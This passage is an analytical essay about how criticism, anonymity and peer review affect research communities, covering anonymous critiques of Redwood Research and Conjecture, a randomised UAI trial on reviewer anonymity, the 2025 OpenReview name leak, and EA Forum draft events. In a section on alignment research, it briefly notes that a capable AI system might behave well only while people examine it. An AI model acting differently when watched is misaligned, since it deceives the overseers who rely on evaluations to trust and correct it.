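Nemeth and colleagues also counted ideas without judging whether they were any good. The setting was much safer than a research forum. The students had no expertise to defend, no grant reviewer would read their suggestions years later, and everyone in the room was working on the same problem. A commenter on a finished post may have no part in solving the author's problem.

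HKUST's *Task conflict and team creativity* (2012) describes later research on workplace teams by Jiing-Lih Farh, Cynthia Lee and Crystal Farh, who found that disagreement about the task helped creativity if it was moderate and came early in a project. This weakens the case for sheltering early ideas from argument, though a few objections from colleagues are very different from sixty comments by strangers. Researchers interviewed in HEC Paris' *Not all team fights kill creativity* say that personal conflict, however, damages the trust people need to try new things, especially when it involves a team's most important members. Many of the complaints about Achmiz were about contempt, which resembles personal conflict more than disagreement about a task.

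The students in these experiments had to remain in the room for twenty minutes, so they could not stay away as Hadfield-Menell did. The experiments therefore could not measure whether the students would have come back the next day.

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues, traced Wikipedia's loss of active editors to a sharp fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. As the encyclopaedia grew, experienced editors became stricter and began using semi-automated tools to undo bad edits quickly. The tools protected articles from vandals but also undid edits by well-meaning newcomers, who were less likely to continue if their first edits were rejected.

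Editors did not reject edits at random, so some of those who left may have been less committed or less suited to the work from the start. An anonymous, automated reversal with little explanation is also harsher in one way than a critical comment, which at least shows that somebody read the contribution. Still, the study shows how a filter can improve current articles while reducing the number of future contributors.

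LessWrong could measure both effects among its own newcomers. Researchers could mix a sample of rejected first posts with accepted ones and ask experts to judge them without seeing the authors' names. They could also have two moderators review the same new posts separately, as NeurIPS did with papers. When the two disagreed, the site could publish or reject the post at random, then count how many authors in each group wrote again within a year. Because the two groups' posts would be of similar quality, rejection would probably explain any difference.

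### The case for more checking

Navaie thinks alignment research suffers from too little scrutiny. In most of machine learning, a method that works 99.9% of the time is a success, but when a failure could be catastrophic, the remaining 0.1% may be what matters. Researchers also can't study such failures by letting them happen, and a capable AI system might behave well only while people are examining it. A claim that a system is safe therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that it plays chess better.

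Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, under which anyone making a major safety claim would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Critics' reports would appear next to the original paper, and people who found flaws would get career credit. Researchers would publish their failures as well as their successes and state how uncertain they were. Navaie also suggests replication bounties and contests to find mistakes.

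Part of the argument rests on the ten-paper pilot study that found no independent verification. However, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some substance, so the researchers were not simply overconfident. The four papers on robustness and on deliberate attempts to make systems fail reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but none of the six on training from human feedback or on interpretability did.

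Navaie classified all ten papers alone and also argues for the code that the results support. If a second person found just one paper that cited an independent check, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of such papers would rise from about 28% to 40%. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers in which a second person will also classify the papers.

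Checking whether a paper cites replications by other teams is a flawed measure, even with a bigger sample, because those replications usually come after the paper is published. Ten papers without such citations could include several that other researchers later confirmed or refuted. Searching the later literature for replications would be a fairer test. The measure works better for outside audits, which an author can arrange before publishing.

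Even if checks are more common than the pilot suggests, Navaie is asking for a kind of criticism that can be more accurate than opinion. A team that reruns an experiment may find that the effect disappears, which is stronger evidence than another reader's impression that the method is doubtful. In the arithmetic at the start, this is like replacing the reviewer who is right 80% of the time with one who is right 95% of the time and so rejects more bad ideas and fewer good ones.

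Critics usually can't test an early-stage idea by replication because it has no result to replicate. Under Navaie's code, authors should label conjecture clearly, which takes only a sentence. Readers who then judge the conjecture have to rely on their expectations about future AI systems, and such expectations were one of the main things the ten safety researchers disagreed about.

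## Anonymous criticism of AI safety organisations

In 2023 two critics published a series on the EA Forum, "Critiques of prominent AI safety labs", under the name Omega because they expected that signing their work would damage their careers. The series covered Redwood Research and Conjecture, and criticised their management as well as their research. By publishing anonymously, the critics also gave up any career credit for their work, which Navaie wants people who find flaws in safety research to get.

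One of the two main authors writing under the pseudonym Omega claimed more than four years' experience as a technical AI safety researcher. The other was a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They chose to criticise organisations with more than $10 million in funding, which they thought could easily spare the time to reply. They said that newcomers picked employers by prominence, and that serious criticism circulated in private conversations that junior people never heard. They told a reader that they hid their names "in order to protect against retaliation". They also warned people not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

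Omega sent each organisation a draft before publishing. The two responded very differently.

### Redwood's reply

Redwood, a nonprofit that started in 2021, had received just over $21 million. About a third of it paid for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran for people working on AI safety. In March 2023 Omega argued that Redwood had produced too little for the money, partly because it had few senior machine learning researchers. In its first big project, Redwood had tried to train a language model that would never describe anyone getting hurt. Omega called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds of researchers had already failed at similar problems. They also said that Redwood left much of its work unpublished, kept some people on work trials for months, and had dismissed staff whose work suffered after personal difficulties.

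Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed with much of this criticism. He called growing too quickly Redwood's most important mistake and regretted that it had given some staff a bad experience. Two people at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned him several times about the pace of growth. Omega's criticism on this point was therefore not new to Redwood, but it informed people outside the organisation, including some who were considering working there. Thomas rejected the charge of ignorance, saying that his team had read the earlier research and consulted experts before starting the project.

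Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that anyone can call the failure of an ambitious project obvious afterwards. People had predicted that many of his own most successful projects would fail. He also rated Redwood's technical head, whose experience Omega had questioned, as highly as a research scientist at a top university. Some of the Omega contributors then revised their opinion. Readers also got Omega to separate Redwood's budget from Constellation's and to acknowledge that Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI a larger grant. These responses usefully filtered the criticism without anyone needing to know who Omega were.

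A former employee commented on the post that working at Redwood had been awful, and that they hadn't known others had similar experiences. Pluralistic ignorance ends this way in the threshold models, but one comment can't show how many people had thought they were alone.

Omega's charge most relevant to research discussion was also their vaguest. More than ten people had told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others at Constellation, for example in lunchtime conversations. One reader objected that the original wording could have described any workplace, and Omega rewrote it. A woman who worked at Constellation and was friendly with Redwood's staff said she had never felt she needed to defer. Both accounts could easily be true, since a visitor hoping for a grant may feel pressure that an established researcher does not notice.

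### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture, a London company, had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. In June 2023 Omega judged its research to be below the standard of a workshop paper and said the company had grown to at least 22 staff without promising results. They advised most people to work elsewhere. They also accused the chief executive of giving investors, charitable funders and government officials different accounts of the company, and said their sources for this had asked for confidentiality.

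Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It asked Omega to rewrite the post as questions and answers, or at least to make it more balanced. It said most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and about 15 people who helped distribute its money. It said either someone had leaked the discussions or one of the authors had taken part in them. Omega replied that over 90% of the post relied on public information and their own impressions. They removed two details that might have come from the confidential discussions, softened the tone and printed Conjecture's response in full.

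Showing the draft therefore corrected some of the text and let readers see the defence alongside the charges, but it also risked exposing the authors. If Conjecture's guess had been right, it would have narrowed the search for them to a few dozen people at most. A critic with one distinctive piece of inside knowledge may have to leave it out to stay anonymous.

Commenters then argued about how much evidence such a post needs. One researcher thought that publicly advising people not to join an organisation required a very high standard of proof. Another replied that nobody demands proof from people who recommend an organisation, so it made little sense to demand much more from those who warn against it. The first researcher was persuaded, though he still wanted more cautious wording. Omega similarly argued that organisations already advertise their strengths and that people get little reward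 for pointing out weaknesses.

### What readers could not check

Anonymity matters little when readers can check a claim themselves, as they could by looking up Redwood's grants or reading Conjecture's posts. But the writers posting as Omega also said that Conjecture was losing goodwill among policymakers, and a reader replied that the writers, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. Omega's writers could not support this claim with any trust they had earned under their real names, as a respected researcher writing openly could have.

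Readers also could not confirm the technical author's experience, which matters for a verdict such as "low-quality". The safety researchers in the TASTE experiment often disagreed about proposals, so one anonymous researcher's low opinion of a lab is weak evidence unless the reasons are persuasive in themselves.

Anonymity made conflicts of interest hard to judge. Omega named other groups that could use more money, including two nonprofits and Hadfield-Menell's lab. Nothing suggests that either author had a connection to any of them, but readers could have checked if the post had been signed.

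*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response on the same forum, demanded that Omega immediately disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It appealed to a "right to face one's accuser" and suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check anonymous critics' credentials and biases. The writer, who had also used a throwaway account, offered in the comments to go through such a check if somebody set one up. Another user took the throwaway account as a sign that fear of the consequences was greater than they had expected, and thought it supported Omega's choice to stay anonymous.

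People sometimes use throwaway accounts for reasons other than fear. In the discussion of *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, one user said that almost everyone on other forums uses a pseudonym, and was pleasantly surprised by how many people in effective altruism post unpopular opinions under their real names.

The proposed panel is a sensible idea. It could confirm that a critic had four years' experience and didn't work for a rival, without publishing the critic's name. But in a field this small, its members might depend on the same funders as everyone else, and a frightened critic would have to trust them. Even with a panel, Conjecture would not have known what its accusers had seen and what they had only heard, and accusations are hard to answer without knowing that. The forum's moderators took a simpler approach. They left anonymous accusations up but began adding a note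 advising readers to wait for serious evidence or corroboration before changing their minds much.

### Critics who signed their names

It is hard to say whether Omega were right to expect retaliation, but some people had criticised the same community openly. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that research on human extinction relied too heavily on one techno-utopian set of values, and that more people should have a say in it. They then wrote on the EA Forum that colleagues, some of them senior, had urged them not to publish and warned that they could lose funding. They said they did not know whether the warnings were justified. Such warnings can discourage criticism even if no funder has threatened anyone, because well-meaning colleagues can pass on an exaggerated fear.

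A couple of months later, *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized* mentioned their account and called it unsurprising. The writer was less afraid of the replies than discouraged by how much people had come to fear each other, and thought that even a friendly suggestion would look like sabotage. Several people disagreed. One commenter said they had always seen critics taken seriously, and asked anyone with a worse experience to describe it, privately if they preferred. The same commenter noticed that the post had twenty upvotes even though the people replying seemed to have had good experiences. Some of those votes may well have come from readers who were too frightened to comment, but this commenter had also upvoted the post while doubting it, so the votes don't measure how many people were afraid.

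In *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* (January 2023), RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, reported repeatedly hearing that people were withholding criticism, mostly for fear of annoying an important funder. RobertM thought that they overestimated the danger and should speak up even if it did cost them money. RobertM's reason was that others can respond to a funder who punishes accurate criticism only if they see both the criticism and the refusal to fund. This is a good argument about what benefits the community, but the critic would bear the whole loss. RobertM could return to a career in software, and acknowledged that many others had less to fall back on.

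One reply described a real but mild loss. The commenter had also dismissed fears of losing opportunities as irrational. Then a longtermist organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future, rejected their job application because they were not convinced by longtermism, which they had criticised in a well-known essay. The commenter found this perfectly fair, and an organisation may reasonably prefer staff who believe in its mission. But publishing a critical view can still lose someone a job even if nobody is vindictive, and the commenter concluded that people who feared losing opportunities were "more correct" than they had thought.

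About ten people calling themselves ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a very long critique, on the EA Forum the same month. They said they were anonymous to protect their careers and funding, and argued that the movement accepted shallow criticism more readily than criticism of its basic assumptions.

Gooen (2023), in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, explained why the fear could be so strong. The movement had only a few funders, whose opinions seemed closely related, so upsetting one could "feel like a lifetime ban" from senior positions. If five funders each have a 10% chance of rejecting a critic, the chance that all five will do so is 1 in 100,000 when they decide independently, but 1 in 10 when they all follow the same opinion. Gooen had worked in grantmaking and knew many of the funders personally, but they still made him nervous.

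He also suspected that the people who could offer the best criticism mostly kept quiet, while the loudest critics had less to lose and often knew less. If so, a funder could read a lot of poor criticism and wrongly conclude that no better objections existed. But a public critic of effective altruism commented under Gooen's post that they were regularly invited to its conferences and found its members more open to criticism than many other communities. The critic did not claim to speak for people in other positions.

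### Comments, money and contracts

Fear of harsh comments, of losing money or work, or of breaking a contract can each keep the same criticism off a forum, but only the fear of comments comes from the critique norm. Moderators can make commenters more polite, but they can't protect a critic's funding. About 94% of Redwood's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, so anyone who criticised Redwood also risked offending a funder that many other researchers relied on. Omega argued that personal ties between Open Philanthropy's staff and Redwood's might have made Open Philanthropy too generous in its judgement of Redwood.

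A pseudonym can protect a writer's funding and job as long as nobody identifies them, but it doesn't release them from a confidentiality agreement. RobertM thought that these agreements did more harm than people assumed and that many conversations were secret only out of habit. In May 2024, Vox reported a much harsher arrangement, in which OpenAI made departing staff choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and possibly losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Employees may also feel pressure without any written rule. *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing*, another EA Forum post, asked readers about withholding views that differed from those of their manager or organisation.

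Anonymity did not protect Omega from harsh comments. In *Omega's Shortform*, the non-technical author wrote that the days after the Conjecture post had been tough and that some commenters seemed to suspect deception. The author felt that people forgot there was a person behind the account and might have phrased things differently if they had known the author's name. The work was also time-consuming. The Redwood post alone had taken at least 50 hours, and the two authors had spent several more hours that week answering comments on the Conjecture post.

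Anonymous criticism may free some people to speak but make others more guarded, including people with far more power than the critics. One forum user wondered how the post about Redwood felt to its staff, who worked very hard and might conclude that their community didn't value them. The same user had heard from several leading figures in effective altruism that they hated posting on the forum because they were scared of the comments. Conjecture said the critique it received would deepen a rift with other safety researchers.

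Some readers still wanted the series to continue. One strongly disagreed with both critiques but offered to help Omega with future posts, and said they had considered writing up their own substantial concerns about Conjecture.

Omega had promised posts on Constellation and Anthropic, but none seem to have appeared. A short break that began in June 2023 has lasted more than three years, and in 2026 the Omega account on LessWrong still showed nothing newer than 2023. A later reader told Omega that there should be more of this kind of reporting because the field had so much inside information and so many conflicts of interest.

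The effects of the two published critiques are also unclear. Before the first one appeared, Redwood was already changing who managed its researchers and planning to give staff more warning before dismissing them, so later improvements there might have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have followed up with the former employees.

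## A randomised trial of anonymity among reviewers

The critics behind Omega chose to be anonymous, so nobody knows how differently they would have written under their own names. The 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) instead assigned anonymity at random among its paper reviewers. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

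### Who could see whom

Three or four reviewers usually assess each UAI paper. They write independent reviews, then discuss the paper in typed posts on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. A meta-reviewer, whose job resembles a journal editor's, reads the reviews and discussion and decides whether to accept the paper.

The experimenters randomly split 701 submissions and the pool of reviewers between two conditions. In one condition, reviewers could see the names of the other people reviewing the same paper, and in the other they couldn't. Reviewers handled papers only from their own condition. After some authors withdrew and some reviewers dropped out, 322 papers remained with names hidden and 310 with names visible, with 289 reviewers in each condition. Reviewers knew that the conference was comparing forms of anonymity and could opt out, but they didn't learn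 the details in advance.

In both conditions, authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other, and the meta-reviewers knew who the reviewers were. The trial therefore tested only whether reviewers behave differently when their fellow reviewers can identify them. Anyone who criticises a LessWrong post under their own name also has to consider how the author and everyone else who reads the criticism will react.

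### The senior reviewers posted more

Reviewers wrote an average of 0.53 discussion posts per assigned paper when names were hidden and 0.46 when they were visible. If anonymity made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). That figure may be too low. Each reviewer handled about four papers, and a talkative one probably posted on several, so the 2,281 reviewer-paper pairs are not all independent.

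The usual argument for anonymity is that junior researchers keep quiet when a professor might remember what they said. Rastogi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students felt more comfortable on discussion boards when anonymous. They therefore split the UAI reviewers into juniors (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers) and seniors (professors and professional researchers). The last two rows of the table are calculated from their published counts.

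| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per assigned paper, juniors | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Posts per assigned paper, seniors | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Assigned papers on which juniors posted at all | 40% | 42% |
| Assigned papers on which seniors posted at all | 33% | 30% |

Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both conditions, and more often than senior reviewers in each. If juniors and seniors in the anonymous condition had each posted at the same rate as their counterparts in the named condition, they would have written about 69 fewer posts, and seniors account for about 61 of those. Rastogi and colleagues call the pattern surprising and recommend further research.

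The pattern might still be chance, since the overall difference was borderline and the article gives no separate test for each group. Even if every pairing is treated as independent, the figures are also compatible with a modest effect on juniors, with anonymity raising the share of papers on which they posted by about five percentage points. But the figures don't support the claim that juniors were mostly silent when their names were visible.

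Senior reviewers might respond more because they have larger reputations to protect and will probably meet the other reviewers again. Fear of comments reportedly deters some leading figures in effective altruism too. Alternatively, a professor whose name is visible may not need to argue much, because the other reviewers already give the professor's review extra weight.

Visible names may affect juniors in two ways that cancel out. A graduate student might fear looking foolish in front of a professor but also want to impress one. Some reviewers told the experimenters that colleagues might appreciate a good review if they knew who wrote it, and that seeing names helped people make connections. If both motives are at work, some juniors could have gone quiet and others spoken up without the average showing it.

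Post counts also don't measure what reviewers wrote. A junior reviewer's "I agree with the other reviewer" counts the same as a page of objections. Rastogi and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers disagreed, which would be a better test of whether anonymity encourages dissent.

### Whose opinion prevailed

Showing reviewers each other's names had its clearest effect on the decisions. Rastogi and colleagues took the 242 papers in each condition that had at least one senior and one junior reviewer. They counted the highest score before the discussion as closest to the decision for an accepted paper, and the lowest for a rejected one. When names were visible, only seniors had given the closest score on 50% of papers and only juniors on 25%, compared with 40% and 29% when names were hidden. Seniors and juniors tied on the rest. The difference between conditions was statistically significant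 (p = 0.04).

The meta-reviewers who made these decisions knew the reviewers' names in both conditions, so they had the same opportunity to favour a famous reviewer in each. The difference therefore probably arose in the discussion, for example because junior reviewers gave way or senior reviewers pressed harder. Senior reviewers wrote fewer posts when their names were visible, so the number of their posts is unlikely to explain the difference.

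Part of the gap may be due to chance in how reviewers were assigned. Seniors made up 63% of the reviewer-paper pairings with visible names and 60% of those with hidden names. That difference would bring decisions slightly closer to senior scores when names were visible, even if the names influenced nobody.

Rastogi and colleagues describe the seniors' extra influence as undue, but they had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. If seniors judge papers better, juniors who defer to them may improve the decisions. The trial can't distinguish this kind of deference from intimidation. In either case, hiding names would make a junior's objection more likely to affect the decision, which is valuable if the junior has noticed something that a senior missed.

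Rastogi and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers scores from invented fellow reviewers. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered high initial scores 64% of the time but raised low ones only 24% of the time. Discussion may therefore reduce support for an idea that a reader likes more easily than it builds support for one that a reader dislikes.

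Another randomised trial, by Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues, tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first in the discussion and found no sign that they do. The cascade described earlier, in which two mistaken readers sink a good post, may therefore be less likely among reviewers who have already studied the paper and written an opinion than among forum readers, who often see a post's score before reading it.

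### Politeness and comfort

Posts were about equally polite whether reviewers' names were hidden or visible, though people who oppose anonymity often worry that it makes discussion ruder. Rastogi and colleagues had an AI model rate the politeness of every post from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names visible. They also found no significant difference when they compared seniors with seniors and juniors with juniors (p = 0.72).

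This is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers knew that the meta-reviewer could see who they were, so they were less free to be rude than someone with a throwaway account. The measure may also miss subtler contempt. Rastogi and colleagues showed the model three example comments and gave the lowest rating to "Please elaborate on how you end up in this mess." With that as its example of rudeness, the model might not give low ratings to some of the short questions that authors complained about on LessWrong.

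In a survey afterwards, the 68 respondents from the anonymous condition rated their comfort in expressing opinions at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and the 64 from the named condition rated theirs at 4.10. The difference was not significant, and the survey gives no evidence that anonymity made people more comfortable. Only about 23% of reviewers responded, so those who had felt most uncomfortable may be missing.

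Respondents still leaned towards anonymity when asked about it in general. On a scale from −2 (strongly in favour of showing names) to +2 (strongly in favour of hiding them), 159 reviewers and meta-reviewers averaged 0.35. Of six considerations, respondents ranked reviewers feeling safe to express opinions as the most important and politeness as the least. Twelve of 167 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, eleven of them at other venues. Some described a reviewer passing names to a paper's authors, who then pressed the other reviewers to be lenient.

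### When the names leaked

Three years after the trial, a leak revealed many reviewers' names to outsiders, a more serious loss of anonymity than being known to fellow reviewers. On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, learned that a bug in OpenReview let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (ICLR's term for meta-reviewers). OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but according to ICLR, people had already collected details of more than 10,000 of the conference's papers, 45% of the total, and were circulating them online. The next day the organisers found that someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

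The organisers discovered outsiders harassing, intimidating and offering bribes to multiple reviewers, and heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. ICLR later said in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. Neither account includes the number of reviewers affected or the number who gave in. The cases show that some reviewers had good reason to want anonymity, but many involved people from outside the ICLR community, so they don't show that criticised authors commonly retaliate.

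ICLR froze the discussions, restored all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussions began, and gave every paper a new area chair. It had received reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so it could not trust any score that had changed after that. Restoring the scores removed the effects of bribes and threats, but it also undid honest changes by reviewers whom an author had persuaded. The new area chairs had to judge how each discussion would have ended. ICLR rejected the papers of members who had tried to collude or had harassed others, and banned them along with the person who had shared the names.

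The relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years, which is some evidence that the repair worked. It can't show how much pressure reviewers had been under, because the organisers had already discarded the affected scores.

The leak affected other conferences less. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that it exposed the names of the chairs of nine papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-processing conferences. The organisers replaced those chairs, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation, though they had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS threatened removal and bans for anyone who exposed, harassed or retaliated against reviewers.

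After a leak like this, ICLR could compare the reviewers whose names leaked with the rest, to see whether the exposed group wrote gentler reviews the following year or stopped reviewing. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Anonymity is also getting harder to guarantee, even without a leak. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) found that published reviews and papers often contain enough clues to narrow down who wrote an anonymous review. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models can often pick out a paper's author from a short list of likely experts. A critic who writes long posts under a pseudonym, as Omega did, may face a similar risk in a field where few people know the subject well.

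### What researchers say about open review

Machine learning researchers were surveyed about this fear a few months before the leak. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,385 answers from people involved in ICLR 2025. The survey mainly concerned open review, in which a conference publishes the reviews but keeps the reviewers' names secret. About a third of reviewers were afraid that someone could identify them from a published review. This fear appeared to be unrelated to career stage, which fits the UAI result and the psychology survey in which tenured and untenured professors were about equally reluctant to speak.

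About 6% of reviewers said they were less critical when a conference used open review, and 12% said they were more critical. Most reported no change. But among those who strongly agreed that they feared identification, 26% said they were less critical and 17% said they were more critical. Some said they wanted to avoid public fights. Publicity may therefore increase criticism overall but reduce it among the people who are most afraid, a difference that can't be seen in an average.

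Rao and colleagues also asked people whether they would be comfortable commenting publicly on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. Only 24% were comfortable using their own names, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% weren't comfortable commenting at all. Taken literally, these answers suggest that a forum requiring real names would lose almost two thirds of the people willing to comment.

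That is probably too pessimistic. In 2013 ICLR allowed only signed comments. In a survey that year, 45% of respondents said they commented happily and another 15% said they commented despite discomfort. Evidently some people who prefer anonymity will sign if they have to. But the conference was much smaller then, and its members may have trusted each other more.

When reviewers can choose whether to sign, they tend to sign favourable reviews, according to an analysis that Tenn describes in *Revealing Peer Reviewer Identities Could Introduce Bias*. This makes it hard to tell from the tone of signed reviews whether signing made the reviewers kinder. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a study in which signed reviews were more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity*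 (2025) also found more appreciative language in signed reviews, but no significant difference in the amount of criticism. If that result holds up, signing may add praise without removing much criticism.

The survey's most relevant evidence on early-stage ideas comes from authors. ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, and 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoided conferences that do this. More than half of those who explained why worried that reviewers elsewhere would hold the earlier rejection against the paper. The third most common reason was that the paper was incomplete. Some respondents were glad that open review kept unfinished papers away, because it saved reviewers' time. Others said they liked to submit such papers to get feedback or to give junior co-authors experience.

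The same rule both filters papers and silences authors, and the survey can't show how many of the missing papers were any good. A pseudonym wouldn't solve the authors' main problem either, because a public rejection follows the paper to the next conference whatever name is on it.

### Would anonymous authors share more?

The UAI trial can't show whether anonymity brings out early-stage ideas, because every author in it was anonymous to the reviewers and had already submitted a finished paper. The reviewers had also agreed to take part and had papers assigned to them, while a forum user can stay away. Testing the effect would require offering anonymity to a random selection of potential authors and counting the posts from everyone in both groups, including people who posted nothing.

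Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of researchers would normally post a draft within three months, and anonymity would raise this to 15%, the trial would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Independent judges would then have to assess the drafts.

Experiments that hide authors' names have mostly tested whether reviewers judge submissions more fairly. A three-year randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* found less bias when reviewers didn't know who the authors were, according to Lab Manager's *Double-Anonymous Peer Review Reduces Reviewer Bias, Finds Three-Year Trial*. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) reports that in a field study of 530 conference submissions, reviewers who could see names favoured senior co-authors, but also first authors who were PhD students.

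The OpenReview leak led some people to call for fully open identities, and prompted Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) to estimate how these might affect reviews in *Who Pays for Open Review?*. They compared ICLR 2026 papers that authors had posted online before review, which let reviewers look up who wrote them, with papers not made public until after the decisions. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but more steeply when reviewers could find the names. The gap between the least and most prestigious teams was only about 0.06 to 0.19 points wider for those papers, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three measures of prestige.

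Authors chose whether to post early, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also had five AI models review identical papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of them gave a famous author 0.2 to 0.6 points more than an obscure one, though this doesn't show how human reviewers behave. An obscure author with a borderline paper has the most to gain from anonymity, because a fraction of a point can decide whether the conference accepts the paper.

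Reviewers for Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science 2023 wrote their first reviews without knowing the authors' names, then learned the names and could revise their reviews. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that they changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews, and that the changes had no significant relationship to the rank of the authors' institutions. A forum could similarly hide names for the first week, which would let readers judge a newcomer's draft on its content and still give the author credit later. But authors who know that their names will appear in a week have almost as much reason as before to keep an unpopular opinion to themselves.

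## Draft events and a planned journal: separating early ideas from finished work

Hiding an author's name does little to help when the work is unfinished. The EA Forum has tried an event called Draft Amnesty, in which users publish posts they consider incomplete, unpolished or uncertain, under a label that warns readers. For more finished work, three researchers tried peer review of Alignment Forum posts in 2021, and a new alignment journal opened for submissions in October 2026.

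### What the label changes

To take part in Draft Amnesty, authors only have to add a tag, which appears in colour beside the post on the front page. Readers who want polished writing can filter out tagged posts. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (March 11-17)*, which the organisers posted in 2024, includes a notice that authors can paste in to warn readers that the draft may not be fully thought through or fact-checked. Authors can choose one of three requests for feedback or write their own. In the first, the author welcomes comments that develop the idea but says that criticism of the argument "won't be as useful at this time". The second is for nearly finished posts and invites the usual constructive feedback. In the third, the author tells critics to "fire away", explaining that they only needed a push to publish.

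The first request could change the decision of the researcher in the earlier example, who kept a rough draft private because comments would save her about three hours but take six to answer. If readers respected the notice and she needed only two hours to reply, posting would be worthwhile. She might also worry less about leaving an objection unanswered, since she had already said she wasn't ready to defend the argument.

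If the filter hides drafts from people who dislike them, a bad draft wastes little time, so the forum can accept more bad drafts to get a good one.

But commenters can ignore the request, and people vote on drafts as they do on any other post. The draft also stays in the author's posting history, where a grantmaker may read it years later. The draft label therefore reduces the work of replying more than it protects the author's reputation.

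The organisers still expect a draft to make sense. An author may write that they skipped a topic because they couldn't face reading an encyclopedia page about it, but a note to "insert moral knowledge stuff" is little use to anyone else. In the comments on *Draft Amnesty* (2026), a user asked whether something that looked like AI-generated LinkedIn filler would be excused. An organiser replied that people would still downvote it, but that he was less likely to remove a poor post from the front page if it was an amnesty draft.

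### Would the drafts have appeared anyway?

The EA Forum's first Draft Amnesty lasted one day in 2022. Toby Tremlett, who now runs the forum's events, turned it into a week in March 2024 and repeated it from 24 February to 2 March 2025. He reported that the 2022 and 2024 events produced equal numbers of posts with more than 50 karma and the 2025 event did better. EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2025)* (2025) lists 52 posts, excluding announcements. Fourteen had at least 50 karma, the median post had 22, and about a fifth had fewer than 10.

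Drafts accounted for 10.8% of the forum's engagement during the 2024 week and 13.2% in 2025. Tremlett doesn't treat a higher share as a success in itself, since people may be reading drafts instead of better posts. He spent most of his time on the event urging people to post, but most of the posts came from people he could not remember prompting.

Tremlett ran further events in October 2025 and from 23 February to 1 March 2026. He wanted to learn whether a second event in the same year would attract a similar number of posts, but no results from either seem to have appeared. They would help show whether the early 2025 event had mainly cleared a backlog of old drafts, in which case the next one should have attracted fewer posts.

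Some of the 52 posts would probably have appeared without the event, and there was no control group, so the total does not establish that the forum's usual standards had been suppressing good drafts. Tremlett announced the 2025 event 26 days before it began, which gave people with nearly finished posts a reason to wait. If authors had held back one post a day during that time, the delay would account for half of the total. Others may have added the tag to posts they were about to publish. The organisers accept fully polished posts, and one of them used an earlier amnesty to publish something he had worked on for months.

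The event also had a deadline and a banner on the forum, which could encourage people to write even without a promise of gentler criticism. The forum's debate weeks are a rough comparison, since they also had a banner and a deadline but invited people to argue.

| Event | Posts | Posts above 50 karma | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Amnesty, February to March 2025 | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| Debate on existential choices, March 2025 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
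| Debate on animal welfare and global health, October 2024 | 25 | 17 | 68% |

Some people thought the October debate was too combative, yet it produced more well-received posts than Draft Amnesty did. Draft Amnesty attracted the most posts overall. Its lower bar may have helped, but authors could also write on any topic. Tremlett had also asked many people to write for the debates. The events differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of gentler criticism.

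Participants gave mixed reasons for delay. In 2024 one organiser was considering publishing an article about wild animals that he had written in late 2022. He had held it back because it wasn't quite finished, it needed editing, and some people wanted to check it first. Another user publicly promised two drafts, didn't deliver them, and later said the task wasn't worth prioritising. A third thought an amnesty would help people who feared harsh criticism, but also found it disheartening to spend weeks on a post and get single-digit karma. A filter that hides drafts won't help authors who fear being ignored, because they need more readers.

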